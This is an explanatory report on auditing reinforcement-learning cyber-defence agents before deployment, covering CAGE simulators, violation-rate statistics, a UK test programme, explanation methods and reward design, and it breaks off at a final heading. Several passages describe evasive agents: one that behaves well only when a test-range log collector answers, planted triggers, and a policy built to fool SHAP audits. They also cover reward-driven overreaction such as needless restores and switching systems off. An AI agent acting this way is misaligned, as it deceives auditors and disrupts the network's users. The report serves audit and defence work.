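# Testing trained cyber-defence agents for aggressive or evasive behaviour before they are fielded

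## What a learned defender is and what a pre-deployment audit looks for

Autonomous cyber defence is software that acts against an intrusion on a computer network without waiting for a person to approve each step. The older form uses playbooks, which are fixed rules, written by security teams, that respond to a known attack signature by isolating the machine or resetting it from a clean image. A learned defender does the same work, but it learns its policy through reinforcement learning instead of following rules that people wrote. The policy is a function that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action it can take. During training, the agent tries actions in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

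Whoever approves a learned defender can't tell when it will wipe a server by reading it, as they could with a playbook, because its policy is stored as thousands or millions of numerical weights. A pre-deployment audit is an attempt to find out by other means before the agent controls a live network. Auditors look particularly for responses out of proportion to the evidence of attack and for behaviour that changes when nobody is testing.

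### How training produces a policy

Agents are trained almost entirely in simulators because, as Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, nobody can train one against live intrusions on a production network.

At each step of the simulation, the network has a true state, which includes the machines an intruder currently controls. The defender sees only an observation built from alerts and scans, some of them false and some missing, and draws an action from the probabilities its policy gives for that observation. The simulator then computes what happens to the machines, the users and the attacker, and returns a reward. One full run is an episode, and the sum of its rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, is the return. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the average return over many episodes. Roughly, actions become more probable when the return that follows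 is better than expected, and less probable when it is worse. The learner usually gathers many steps of experience between adjustments. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, adapted the code of winning agents from one public competition and found that it updated the weights once every 20,000 steps.

Most simulators give the defender only a few actions. It can monitor the network, analyse one machine for signs of intrusion, remove a malicious process, restore a machine from a clean image, deploy a decoy service to mislead the attacker, or isolate a machine or a whole segment by blocking its traffic. Restoring is the drastic option, since it evicts the intruder but also interrupts everyone who was using the machine.

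Training tends to preserve whatever behaviour raised the return in simulation, whether it was sound defensive practice or worked only because of how one simulated attacker happened to act.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Much of the published evidence comes from one simulator, CybORG, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group released openly in 2021. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, run on it. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, supports the challenges, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025).

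The second challenge, CAGE 2, was small. Lohn and colleagues counted thirteen computers, 62 observations and 158 possible defensive actions. The winning entry chose from 36 of those actions, and its neural networks had 20,938 weights in total.

CAGE 4, from 2024, is larger and divides the defence among five blue agents (defenders). Each guards a segment of an enterprise network for 500 steps against a scripted red agent (the attacker). The red agent tracks its progress on each machine and picks its next move there from a fixed table of probabilities. Once it has full control of a machine and has scanned the surrounding subnet, for instance, it is equally likely to degrade the machine's services or carry out its final damaging action. A Restore occupies a blue agent for five steps, a Remove for three, and an Analyse or a decoy for two. The reward consists of penalties for work the simulated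 users lose, services they cannot reach and damaging actions the attacker completes, with a further one-point penalty for each Restore. Entrants compete on mean return per episode, which combines every kind of harm into one number, so a defender can score well while restoring machines it had little reason to touch.

### Aggressive responses, evasive behaviour and their causes

An aggressive response is an action that is more disruptive, wider or further outside the agent's authorised scope than the evidence of attack warrants. Suppose the defender's only evidence is an alert about one port scan from one office workstation. Analysing the workstation would be proportionate, but restoring the department's file server and disconnecting the two hundred people working on it would be aggressive. It would be aggressive even if the server later turned out to be infected, because nothing the defender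 had observed pointed to the server.

Evasive behaviour changes depending on whether anyone is testing or watching the agent, or hides harm from the people or measures used to check the agent. For example, every machine on a test range might send its logs to a collector at a particular address. A defender that restores machines sparingly when that collector responds, but every hour when it doesn't, would pass every test on the range and then disrupt a live network that had no such collector.

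Neither definition involves intention, so an auditor doesn't need to decide whether a network of 20,000 weights could intend anything. From here on, "disposition" means only what a policy would do across situations, including those no test has produced, so even a thermostat has one. The defender in the collector example can respond to the collector without any concept of a test if the collector's presence correlated with some difference in reward during training, or if somebody planted the association.

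A harder problem is that a Restore on a clean server looks the same to an observer whatever the reason for it. The defender may have had poor information. If a faulty sensor reported malware, a careful human analyst might have restored the server too, and the sensor is what needs fixing.

The agent may instead have learned the habit from its reward. In a simplified network where the penalty is 1 point for a Restore and 20 for leaving an intruder in place, a policy that maximises return will restore a machine whenever the probability of infection exceeds 1/20. For observations just above that threshold, about nineteen of every twenty restored machines are clean. The training has worked as designed, and the fault is in the penalties. Lohn and colleagues describe the extreme version, an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems and which does so by switching every system off.

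The remaining possibility is that the Restore is part of behaviour that appears only under a condition the tests don't include. The condition might be innocent, such as a network larger than any in training or a long period without attacks. It might also be a trigger, an input pattern that somebody planted to make the policy behave differently.

These explanations require different evidence. An auditor can detect poor information fairly directly by comparing the simulator's true state with what the agent observed. A taught habit recurs whenever similar observations recur, and retraining the agent with a larger penalty for Restore should weaken it. Behaviour that depends on a particular condition does not appear in the test record unless that condition occurs during testing, which makes it by far the hardest to rule out.

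### What the auditor can get at

How much an audit can examine depends on what the developer provides. At the least, the auditor can run the agent for any number of episodes and, if the interface permits, give it made-up observations that did not occur in any episode. The auditor can then measure how often the agent restores machines, which machines it restores, and after which alerts.

An auditor who can read the agent's weights can calculate the exact probability of each action for a given observation instead of estimating it from samples, and can trace which inputs influenced a decision. The auditor can also search for an observation that makes the agent restore a healthy machine, or try to prove that none exists within some range. But the weights do not show which observations a real network will generate.

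An auditor who can see the training data and the reward can investigate why the agent behaves as it does. They can check how much the reward penalises a Restore action, list the conditions the agent met in training, and retrain it with one thing changed. Reading the training code can also expose gaps that would not be obvious from the finished policy. For example, Rice and colleagues found that 25 parallel training environments for one CAGE 4 defender all used the same random seed.

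The fuller kinds of access may be hard to get outside research. Lohn and colleagues observe that companies currently decide how much autonomy their products have, and that intellectual property concerns keep the products' reasoning and capabilities opaque. A buyer of such a product might only be able to run the agent.

### What a run of clean episodes establishes

Someone who can only run the agent will mostly count violations. Suppose the agent commits a defined violation, such as restoring a server with no alert on it, in a fraction p of episodes. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none occur, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

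With 3,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1%. With 100, the number Rice and colleagues use for most of their comparisons, it is only about 3%. A violation that occurs once in a thousand episodes has a 90% chance of not appearing in a hundred. If one violation does appear in n episodes, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Simulated episodes run quickly, at least on small networks. On the hardware Lohn and colleagues used, CybORG took 3.15 milliseconds per step and the agent took 0.97 milliseconds to choose an action. At that speed, a 500-step episode lasts about two seconds and 3,000 episodes take under two hours. Bounding a rate at one in a million requires three million clean episodes, which would take about ten weeks on one machine. A network the size of CAGE 4's would presumably take longer, though running many machines in parallel would reduce the time.

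The arithmetic rests on two assumptions that are easy to violate. One is that the episodes are independent. Rice and colleagues found that one defender's evaluation script visits at most 12 distinct episodes when it runs on 12 parallel workers. A tester could count 3,000 clean episodes from such a script when only 12 are distinct, and the bound for 12 episodes is 22%.

The other, more serious assumption is that situations arise as often on the live network as in the tests. Suppose a defender always wipes servers during a planned maintenance window, and the simulator generates such a window in one episode out of 10,000. The defender then has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a violation. If the real organisation holds maintenance one day in fifty, the violation will occur on 2% of days, twenty times the bound that the tests appeared to give. If the simulator never generates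 maintenance windows, running more episodes will not reveal the violation.

The review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) found that researchers most often validate a policy in the environment where they trained it. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents can end up optimised for that environment without gaining the capabilities the operational task demands. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the researchers had built only one virtualised network, so they trained their defenders in a simulator and reserved the network for testing whether the agents could generalise. A clean result on one reserved network is still weak evidence of how an agent will behave under conditions that network does not contain. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) also asks for emulation, which uses networks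 of running machines in place of a simplified model, and for a tool that replays episodes so that developers can diagnose what an agent did. Both would help an auditor.

### Where deployment stands

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Three years earlier, in 2023, Lohn and colleagues had also found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. It is hard to prove that none exists, since a military user might not announce such a system, but the two statements agree.

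Defenders built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are a separate line of work, but their developers are similarly cautious. In *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 85.7% of the defensive systems had some ability to act on their own, compared with all of the offensive ones. Developers generally kept the defensive systems to lower-risk tasks such as sorting alerts or running predefined fixes. The survey attributes the gap partly to technical capability and partly to how much risk developers will accept.

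Within five years, the UK's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, plans to have an operational national defence capability that uses autonomous software agents, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), funded by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), argues that the duty to check an agent's reliability and risk profile before deployment grows as simulators come closer to operational networks.

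### The British test process

The same laboratory funded the most developed test process that has been publicly described. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which ran for four years to March 2025, aimed to build self-defending military systems. Dstl's *Automatic Jack* (2021), a statement of requirement for one of the programme's tools, gives the goal as agents that respond to an adversary "without human intervention". The contract was for a trained attacker, and the unredacted text requires conventional software verification but does not set out how to evaluate a defender.

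The public account of how these agents are evaluated comes from a contractor, QinetiQ. Its *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* says that the engineering firm Frazer-Nash led the supply of agents, while QinetiQ and its training subsidiary evaluated them. QinetiQ says it developed Dstl's blueprint for test and evaluation into a six-phase process built around repeated evaluation and a running estimate of the main risks, but it does not name the phases. In the demonstration project, other companies trained the agents. QinetiQ evaluated them in a simulator called PrimAITE, then moved the best performer to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both represented a military communications network, with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives.

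The evaluators scored mission success rather than the agent's training reward. They first measured it with no attack and no defender as a baseline. They then looked at the effect of attacks, how well the defender recovered the network afterwards, how well it generalised across scenarios, and any harm it did when nobody was attacking. The last measurement directly checks for aggressive response, because with no intruder on the network, the defender caused any fall below the baseline.

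It would not catch a defender that behaves well in quiet periods but overreacts to small attacks, because during an attack the mission score combines the damage from both sides. Separating the two would require a comparison with a more restrained defender facing the same attack. The move from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE comes closest to a test for evasive behaviour, since an agent that relied on some peculiarity of the simulator might behave differently in PalisAIDE. QinetiQ found gaps between the two environments, which it traced to how they were configured, and concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. But both were test environments supplied by QinetiQ's part of the programme. The evaluators were independent of the companies that trained the agents, but they still relied on the assumptions in the networks.

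Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which QinetiQ's evaluations helped the trainers improve their agents. This is sensible engineering, but after a few rounds a good score partly reflects fitting the agent to the evaluator's scenarios, and the 3/n bound no longer applies to episodes that helped to shape or select the policy. Auditors would want a fresh test set at the end. The newsletter also mentions plans for the programme's first exercise with human attackers, against a different agent, which could produce some situations that scripts do not.

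QinetiQ's account includes no scores and no pass mark. It lists "acceptance frameworks" among the work still to do before deployment.

### What the CSET and CETaS report asks for

The policy literature has the same gap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute each published an edition of the report by Lohn and colleagues. CSET confirms that the content is identical, so the two editions count as one source. The report draws on 23 interviews with experts in government, industry, academia and international law.

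The authors derived six requirements from those interviews, beyond performance and functionality, for a system that an organisation could trust in the field. It should adapt as threats change, log its decisions and their rationale, let operators redirect or terminate it, give them enough data to follow what is happening, resist theft and tampering, and work in environments that differ from the one it trained in. Logging is the most relevant to aggressive response, because the authors want the logs to help show that actions were lawful and proportionate. The requirement to work in unfamiliar environments is only loosely relevant to evasive behaviour. An agent may fail on a new network even if it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and one that passes on several test networks may still behave differently on a live one.

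Lohn and colleagues also want authorisation to depend on risk, perhaps through graded levels like those for self-driving vehicles, and they ask whether some actions should always need a human decision. Permanently wiping a user's computer is one of their examples of a risky action. However, an agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage. With each action it exempts from approval, an organisation must rely more on evidence gathered beforehand, and Lohn and colleagues state that "perfect test coverage is impossible". They recommend more varied test environments and ask policymakers to set the acceptance thresholds, but propose no figures.

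## Explaining a trained defender's decisions: a hierarchical agent in the CAGE challenge

Counting violations shows an auditor how often a defender restores machines needlessly but not why, so it is hard to predict where else the same thing will happen. Explanation methods are meant to identify which parts of an observation a decision depended on. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to apply them to a learned defender. They wanted to know whether their agents were really defending the network or doing so only "as a side effect of an unintended objective".

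### The controller and its subagents

The agent played CAGE 2, whose network has thirteen machines in three subnets. The first contains five user machines, the second contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server, on which a simulated factory depends. At each step the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary machine and 1 point for every server on which the attacker has administrator access. The defender also loses 10 points when the attacker disrupts the operational server and 1 point for each Restore. There is no way to gain points, so the best possible return is zero.

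CAGE 2 provides two scripted attackers. BLine already knows the network's layout and heads almost straight for the operational server, while Meander does not and scans each subnet broadly before moving on. Foley and colleagues trained specialised subagents against each attacker and added a controller to choose which one acts. They trained all the subagents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much one update can change the policy.

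They built two alternative specialists for BLine. The Action Knowledge (AK) subagent receives the ordinary 52-bit observation, four bits per machine, plus one bit for whether its last action succeeded. The State Representation (SR) subagent receives two numbers per machine, one for activity and one for compromise, plus the same success flag. During training, both also received a "curiosity" reward for reaching unfamiliar states, because BLine's route is so predictable that a defender can easily overfit to it.

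The specialists did worse against the wrong attacker, one of them far worse. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, SR averaged −12.95 against BLine and −269.64 against Meander. The Meander specialist was more even, averaging −17.71 against Meander and −24.91 against BLine. Performance therefore depends heavily on the controller. An older controller, also trained with reinforcement learning, identified BLine correctly 76.8% of the time when it had to decide at the fourth step, and never identified Meander.

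To improve on this, Foley and colleagues recorded the attackers' actions and outcomes and drew them as graphs. The graphs showed that the two attackers differ within four steps, so the researchers wrote a rule to tell them apart. If the attacker scans two different machines in that time, it is Meander. Otherwise it is BLine, or there is only an ordinary user. The rule was right in all 1,000 test episodes, as was a second controller that learned its predictions from the last four observations. With that learned controller and SR, the whole defender averaged −13.00 against BLine and −17.56 against Meander. The group's earlier design, which had the best score in the first CAGE challenge, scored −18.49 and −47.60.

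So the defender improved most from an explanation of the attackers, which also produced a rule that anyone can read. An auditor can see from the rule alone that the controller will classify an unfamiliar attacker who scans only one machine in the first four steps as BLine, and won't change that classification during the episode. Given how SR performed against Meander, that is an obvious case to test, and an auditor can find it without access to the weights.

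### Removing inputs from the defender

The subagents themselves are neural networks, so Foley and colleagues tried an ablation study, removing one kind of information at a time and comparing the returns. The three kinds were whether the last action succeeded, what access the attacker had to each machine, and whether the attacker had scanned each machine.

The Meander specialist's average fell from −17.71 to −781.23 without the access information and to −44.70 without the scan information. Of the two BLine specialists, AK also depended most on the access information. SR depended most on the scan information, although losing the access information also lowered its average sharply. Removing the success flag had a smaller effect on both, lowering AK's average to −30.42 and SR's to −40.6.

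Foley and colleagues report these effects only as changes in return, without the actions behind them, which makes it hard to judge the defender's restraint. The defender takes one action per step, so restores can account for at most 100 points of penalty in a 100-step episode. The drop to −781 must therefore come mainly from an attacker that the defender failed to stop. The drop to −44.70 is ambiguous, because the 27 extra points lost could come from 27 needless restores, or from two disruptions of the operational server and a few compromised machines. A count of restores in the same episodes would have shown which explanation was right.

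It is also unclear whether they retrained the subagents after removing each input. Blanking an input to a trained network gives it observations unlike any in its training, which may itself cause some of the drop in performance. Retraining avoids this problem but measures how useful the information is to some defender, which may differ from how this one used it.

### Feature attribution

As a second check, Foley and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a feature attribution method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the payout is a number the policy produces, such as the probability of a Restore, and the players are the n inputs. Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S keep their observed values and the others take values from a background sample. The score of input i is then

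φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output moves when input i arrives, and averages over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. The scores add up to the difference between this decision's output and the background average. With 52 inputs there are about 4.5 million billion sets, so in practice software estimates the sum from a sample.

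For all the subagents, SHAP ranked the attacker's access first and scans second, with the success flag last where there was one. This differs from the ablation result for SR, where losing the scan information did the most harm. Both results can be right, because SHAP measures how far an input moves the policy's output at a given observation, while ablation measures the effect on a whole episode. An input that changes only a few decisions may still have a large effect on the episode if those decisions are important.

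Foley and colleagues conclude that the agents "are aware that they need to remove the attackers from hosts", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the agents' decisions depend on information about the attacker's access. The ranking would look much the same for a defender that restores a machine at the first hint of access and one that analyses the machine first, because both depend on that information.

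### An invented case: restoring by position

Attribution can reveal more about a single decision. Suppose a defender considers each machine separately and uses two yes-or-no inputs: whether the machine has an alert and whether it is next to the main database. Its probability of restoring the machine is as follows.

| | Away from the database | Next to the database |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0.05 | 0.80 |
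| Alert | 0.15 | 0.90 |

One day the agent restores a machine that has an alert and sits next to the database. In the incident log, this looks like a reasonable response to the alert.

The background is a quiet machine away from the database, which the defender restores with probability 0.05. Adding the alert raises this probability by 0.10 and adding position raises it by 0.75, regardless of which is added first. The SHAP scores are therefore 0.10 for the alert and 0.75 for position, which sum to 0.85, the difference between the final probability of 0.90 and the starting 0.05. The defender restored the machine mostly because of its position. An auditor can confirm this by running the defender on a quiet network, where it should restore machines beside the database 80% of the time.

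But the result depends on the background. If the analyst had used only quiet machines next to the database as the background, position would never have varied and would have scored zero. The alert would have received all of the remaining 0.10, so the same decision would have looked like a response to an alert.

In the extreme case, if a defender restores one particular server whatever it observes, every input scores zero because no input makes any difference. The habit appears only in the starting probability, which a ranking of inputs leaves out. Foley and colleagues' ranking also could not have shown a preference for certain positions, because it pooled the inputs from all thirteen machines into three types. An auditor looking for such habits would need to break the scores down by machine and check how often the defender restores each machine on average.

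### Trees, clusters and counterfactuals

*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution with several other families of explanation. Distillation approximates the policy with a small decision tree or set of rules that a person can read. The analyst runs the defender, records each observation and the action the defender chose, and fits the tree or rules to predict those actions. Fidelity is the share of observations on which the approximation and the policy choose the same action. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also approximates the policy, but it fits a simple linear model to the policy's behaviour around one observation.

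Another option is to build part of the defender in readable form from the start. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a project's account of its own work, describes CAGE 2 defenders built as behaviour trees (flowcharts of checks and actions) with learned components inside. People can read the flowchart directly, without an approximation, but the learned components still need explaining.

Trajectory methods look at sequences of decisions. One of them, CODEX, groups episodes with similar behaviour. When Goel and colleagues applied a version of it to a learning attacker, the episodes fell into three groups: the attacker mostly failed in one, mostly explored in another and pursued its goal in the third. An auditor of a defender could look for a group of episodes with many restores and no intruder, then read a few of them in full. The grouping finds the pattern but doesn't explain its cause.

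A counterfactual explanation identifies a change, preferably the smallest one, that would have led to a different decision. For example, it might show that the defender would not have restored the server without the alert. For a 52-bit observation, there are 52 ways to change one bit and 1,326 ways to change two. Lohn and colleagues measured about a millisecond per decision for a CAGE 2 agent, and at that speed an auditor could test all these changes in under two seconds. The auditor would have to discard the altered observations that describe impossible situations. More ambitious methods use a causal model of the environment to estimate what would have followed from a different action, but Goel and colleagues consider them resource-intensive and difficult to scale.

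A simpler approach is to track what the agent's actions did. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied two open-source CAGE 2 defenders by simplifying the states and actions and following important events. The defenders generally cleared an infiltration within one or two steps, yet certain important actions were ineffective between 40% and 99% of the time. A SHAP ranking could not have revealed this because it contains no information about an action's consequences. An ineffective action isn't necessarily aggressive, however. CybORG makes some valid actions fail at random, so an auditor would have to separate a justified Restore that failed from one that had nothing to remove.

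### Reading the training run

The methods so far examine a finished policy. Goel and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, propose watching the policy form. Their framework records the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward from taking each action in a given state. It also records the temporal-difference error, the amount by which one step of experience contradicts such an estimate:

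δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ discounts later rewards. The third signal comes from prioritised experience replay, in which the agent stores past steps and learns more often from those with large errors. The priorities show which experiences are shaping the policy.

Goel and colleagues tested this on attackers in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's network attack simulator, using networks of 12 to 500 nodes. Developers often add prioritised replay to speed up learning, but it lowered the final reward in the networks of 100 and 500 nodes. Based on the error records, this was probably because the attacker kept replaying surprising experiences that taught it little.

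In another experiment, an attacker was trained with PPO on the 500-node network. Between episodes 19 and 25, it lost almost all variety in its choices while its reward was still improving. The reward later fell, and from episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the attacker's dominant action was connecting to a Git service. Anyone watching only the reward would have noticed the problem late. The loss of variety is therefore a useful warning, although the order of events doesn't prove that it caused the fall in reward.

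A similar record for a defender might show when the estimated value of Restore rose above that of Analyse, and which experiences caused the change. Goel and colleagues say the approach extends naturally to defenders, but they did not test it on trained ones. The "defenders" in their experiments were scripted changes to the environment, such as resetting each compromised node with a probability of 0.3.

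PPO, which Foley and colleagues used for their subagents, normally has no Q-value for each action and no replay priorities, so an auditor would have to rely on changes in the action probabilities. The developer must also have saved the signals during training. Even if a policy has settled firmly on its choices, they may be sensible, so the auditor would still need to check what they are.

### Letting an explanation score control the action

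Other researchers have used explanations to train the defender itself. *DeepXplain* (2026) rewards the policy for decisions whose explanations match the evidence, and reports more compact and faithful explanations than a method applied after training. The same group concedes in *DeepFaith* (2026) that the output remains "machine-centric" and does not directly help with communication to analysts. For an auditor, such explanations are also weaker as an independent check, because their quality is partly a product of the training.

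Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (April 2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, go further by using an explanation score to decide when the system may act without a person. Their design first learns a causal graph from past network records and turns it into a map of permitted investigation steps. For instance, the system can't go from an initial alert to a declared fix without collecting evidence. Two policies then consider the permitted actions, one rewarded for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruption that the evidence doesn't justify.

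The score for a state is

ETS = w₁ · Clarity + w₂ · Completeness + w₃ · Confidence,

with weights that add up to 1 and a final value between 0 and 1. Clarity rises when the attribution concentrates on a few inputs and the ranking of actions survives small changes to the observation. Completeness depends partly on how many similar states the system has stored from training. Confidence rises when one action is clearly ahead and the two policies agree. If the score is too low, or the policies disagree too much, the system hands the decision to a person.

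Zhang and colleagues tested the design on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. The design caught 96.1% of attacks. It misclassified 1.8% of benign samples as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. This false-positive rate rose to 59.4% without the causal graph and to 21.2% without the cautious policy. They did not test a version without the explanation score, so the score's contribution is unknown.

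These results are also for labelling traffic as attack or benign, which is a different task from deciding whether to isolate a machine. The published precision and error rates imply that the test data had roughly six attack samples for every benign one. If only one sample in a thousand were an attack, which is still a high share for many networks, the same error rates would produce about nineteen false alarms for each attack caught.

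In the published algorithm, the system computes the gate's score only after it has simulated or executed the action. If it has executed the action, a low score can stop the next step but not that one. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe high-scoring decisions as eligible for execution, which suggests they intended the score to be computed first.

Even in the right order, the score would not directly measure whether an action is proportionate. Zhang and colleagues report that the score rises with agreement between the policies, but agreement is one of its inputs, so some of that relationship is built in. They acknowledge that the two policies could share a blind spot. If both had learned to isolate a certain kind of machine too readily, they could agree completely in a familiar state with a clear attribution, and the action would go ahead.

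### How explanations can mislead an auditor

An explanation covers only the observations that someone chose to examine. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) applied SHAP, LIME and a third method to 80 test cases to check that a defender of vehicle networks relied on real signs of threat. If those cases were a random sample, a habit that affects up to 3.7% of observations could still be missing from all 80, by the same arithmetic as for clean episodes. The CAGE 2 observation in Foley and colleagues' study allows nine combinations of activity and access for each machine, or about 2.5 trillion for the network, though most will never occur.

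A distilled tree can omit rare behaviour even when the analyst's data include it. If a defender wipes servers under a condition present in one observation out of 10,000, a tree with no branch for that condition can still match the policy on 99.99% of them. Analysts keep trees small so that people can read them, and a branch that improves fidelity by only 0.01 percentage points is among the first they remove.

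Goel and colleagues note that explanations which work by altering inputs can also be made deliberately misleading. SHAP, for example, combines parts of a real observation with parts of background ones, and many of the resulting mixtures would never occur on a network. Someone who wanted to hide an agent's habit could build a policy that recognises these mixtures and responds to them innocuously. The policy could choose which machines to restore by their position on the live network, but appear to rely on alerts whenever an analyst ran SHAP. This is evasive behaviour in the sense used here, with the explanation software as the test.

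An outside attacker might also exploit the explanations. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) suggests that a future attacker might learn to spread its real attack across ten sensors and add a large, harmless disturbance to an eleventh. SHAP would then point the analyst to the eleventh sensor. The paper did not test this scenario. As a remedy, it proposes using models that are readable by design. Methods that inspect the network's internal activations, including the interpretability tools for language models, are another option, but they have their own weaknesses.

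The best argument for explanations is that an auditor can use them as hypotheses for behavioural tests without having to believe them. The test result is valid whether or not the explanation was accurate. In the database example, SHAP suggests that the defender will restore quiet machines in one part of the network, and running a few hundred quiet episodes would show whether it does. If the explanation was wrong, the test would waste perhaps an hour of simulation.

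I find this persuasive for explanations that raise suspicion but much less so for reassuring ones, because an auditor who sees a sensible ranking may decide a test is unnecessary.

Foley and colleagues' study suggests some tests of this kind. One is to hide the scan information from the Meander specialist again and count its restores, which would show whether they account for the 27 lost points. Another is to use an attacker that scans a single machine in the first four steps and then behaves like Meander, and see what the BLine specialist does to the network over the remaining 96 steps.

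## Does the reward teach restraint? Two experiments on costly actions and neglected machines

An auditor who has the training reward can get some idea of the habits it will encourage before running any episodes, because the reward sets how much a learned defender loses for each kind of harm and each penalised action. Two experiments published in 2026 help show how far an auditor can trust such a reading. In one, researchers trained defenders on several rewards and counted how often each restored machines. In the other, researchers left three important servers out of the reward and measured how well the defender protected them.

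### Reading a reward before training

The standard CAGE 2 reward, with the penalties already described, is a convenient example. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, write it as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − b − 10m.

Here h is the number of compromised ordinary machines and s is the number of compromised servers. The variable b is 1 when the defender uses Restore, and m is 1 when the operational server is disrupted. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker starts every episode on a user machine and the defender cannot remove it from there.

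One Restore carries the same penalty as leaving a server compromised for one step, or a user machine for ten. One disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as ten Restores. An auditor would therefore expect a defender trained on this reward to restore servers almost at once and to tolerate intruders on user machines for longer.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison as one of eight checks on a reward in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They find the point at which the reward values two outcomes equally, then ask whether people would accept that trade. They also check for outcomes missing from the reward, because an agent neither gains nor loses reward for them.

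The CAGE 2 formula deducts one point for restoring a machine, whether it is infected or clean. In the ransomware scenario of the *NetForge RL* (2026) simulator, by contrast, the defender gains 5 points for isolating a compromised machine and loses 2 for isolating a clean one. If the machine is compromised with probability p, isolating it gains 5p − 2(1 − p) on average, ignoring the penalty for the action itself and any later effects. That is positive once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. An organisation that thinks a 29% chance of compromise is too low to justify cutting somebody off can object before anyone trains an agent.

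In the same simulator's industrial scenarios, the defender loses 10,000 points if the attacker physically destroys a controller. If the penalty for isolating a healthy machine were still 2 points there, the defender would gain by doing so whenever it cut the chance of destruction by more than 1 in 5,000.

### Five rewards and two simulators

Dense rewards, like CAGE 2's, score many kinds of state and action at almost every step. A sparse reward is zero except in one or two kinds of state. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but their designers have to decide how much each state or action counts relative to the others, often with little justification. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared five rewards, shown here with the points the defender receives at each step.

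| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no machine is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every machine is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine | Not used |
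| Complex dense negative | −1 for each compromised machine, −0.5 for a Restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

Yawning Titan is an abstract simulator. Bates and colleagues set it up as a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 machines with a fixed entry point. The attacker attacks on 90% of steps and otherwise does nothing, and its attacks always succeed. The defender can scan the network or restore a machine, and in half of the experiments it can also place decoys. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with some bugs removed. Bates and colleagues always used BLine as the attacker in it.

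For each combination of reward and setting, they trained 25 defenders from different random starting points and ran each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Most of the training used PPO. In Yawning Titan, they also varied whether the attacker or the defender moved first within a step, or randomised the order.

### Compromises that disappear before scoring

The order of moves affects what the reward, the usual measure of performance, reflects. Simulators normally calculate it at the end of a step, so if the attacker takes over a machine and the defender then restores it within the same step, the compromise appears in neither the reward nor the defender's next observation.

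Bates and colleagues therefore introduced a ground truth score. For each step t it takes the larger of two counts of compromised machines, one from within the step and one from its end:

Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end).

In one example, the attacker takes a third machine and the defender then restores one, leaving two compromised at the end. The score (lower is better) is max(3, 2) = 3, whereas the usual measure would count two.

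In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward collected the maximum 100 points per episode, even though the attacker took a machine on 90% of steps, for a ground truth score of 0.90. The reward did not reflect these compromises because the defender cleaned up the machine each time.

An auditor can calculate this score only in a simulator, where the true state is available. The score counts only compromised machines, so it does not penalise a defender that interrupts users by continually resetting machines. An auditor therefore needs to count the defender's actions as well.

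### Average results and worst cases

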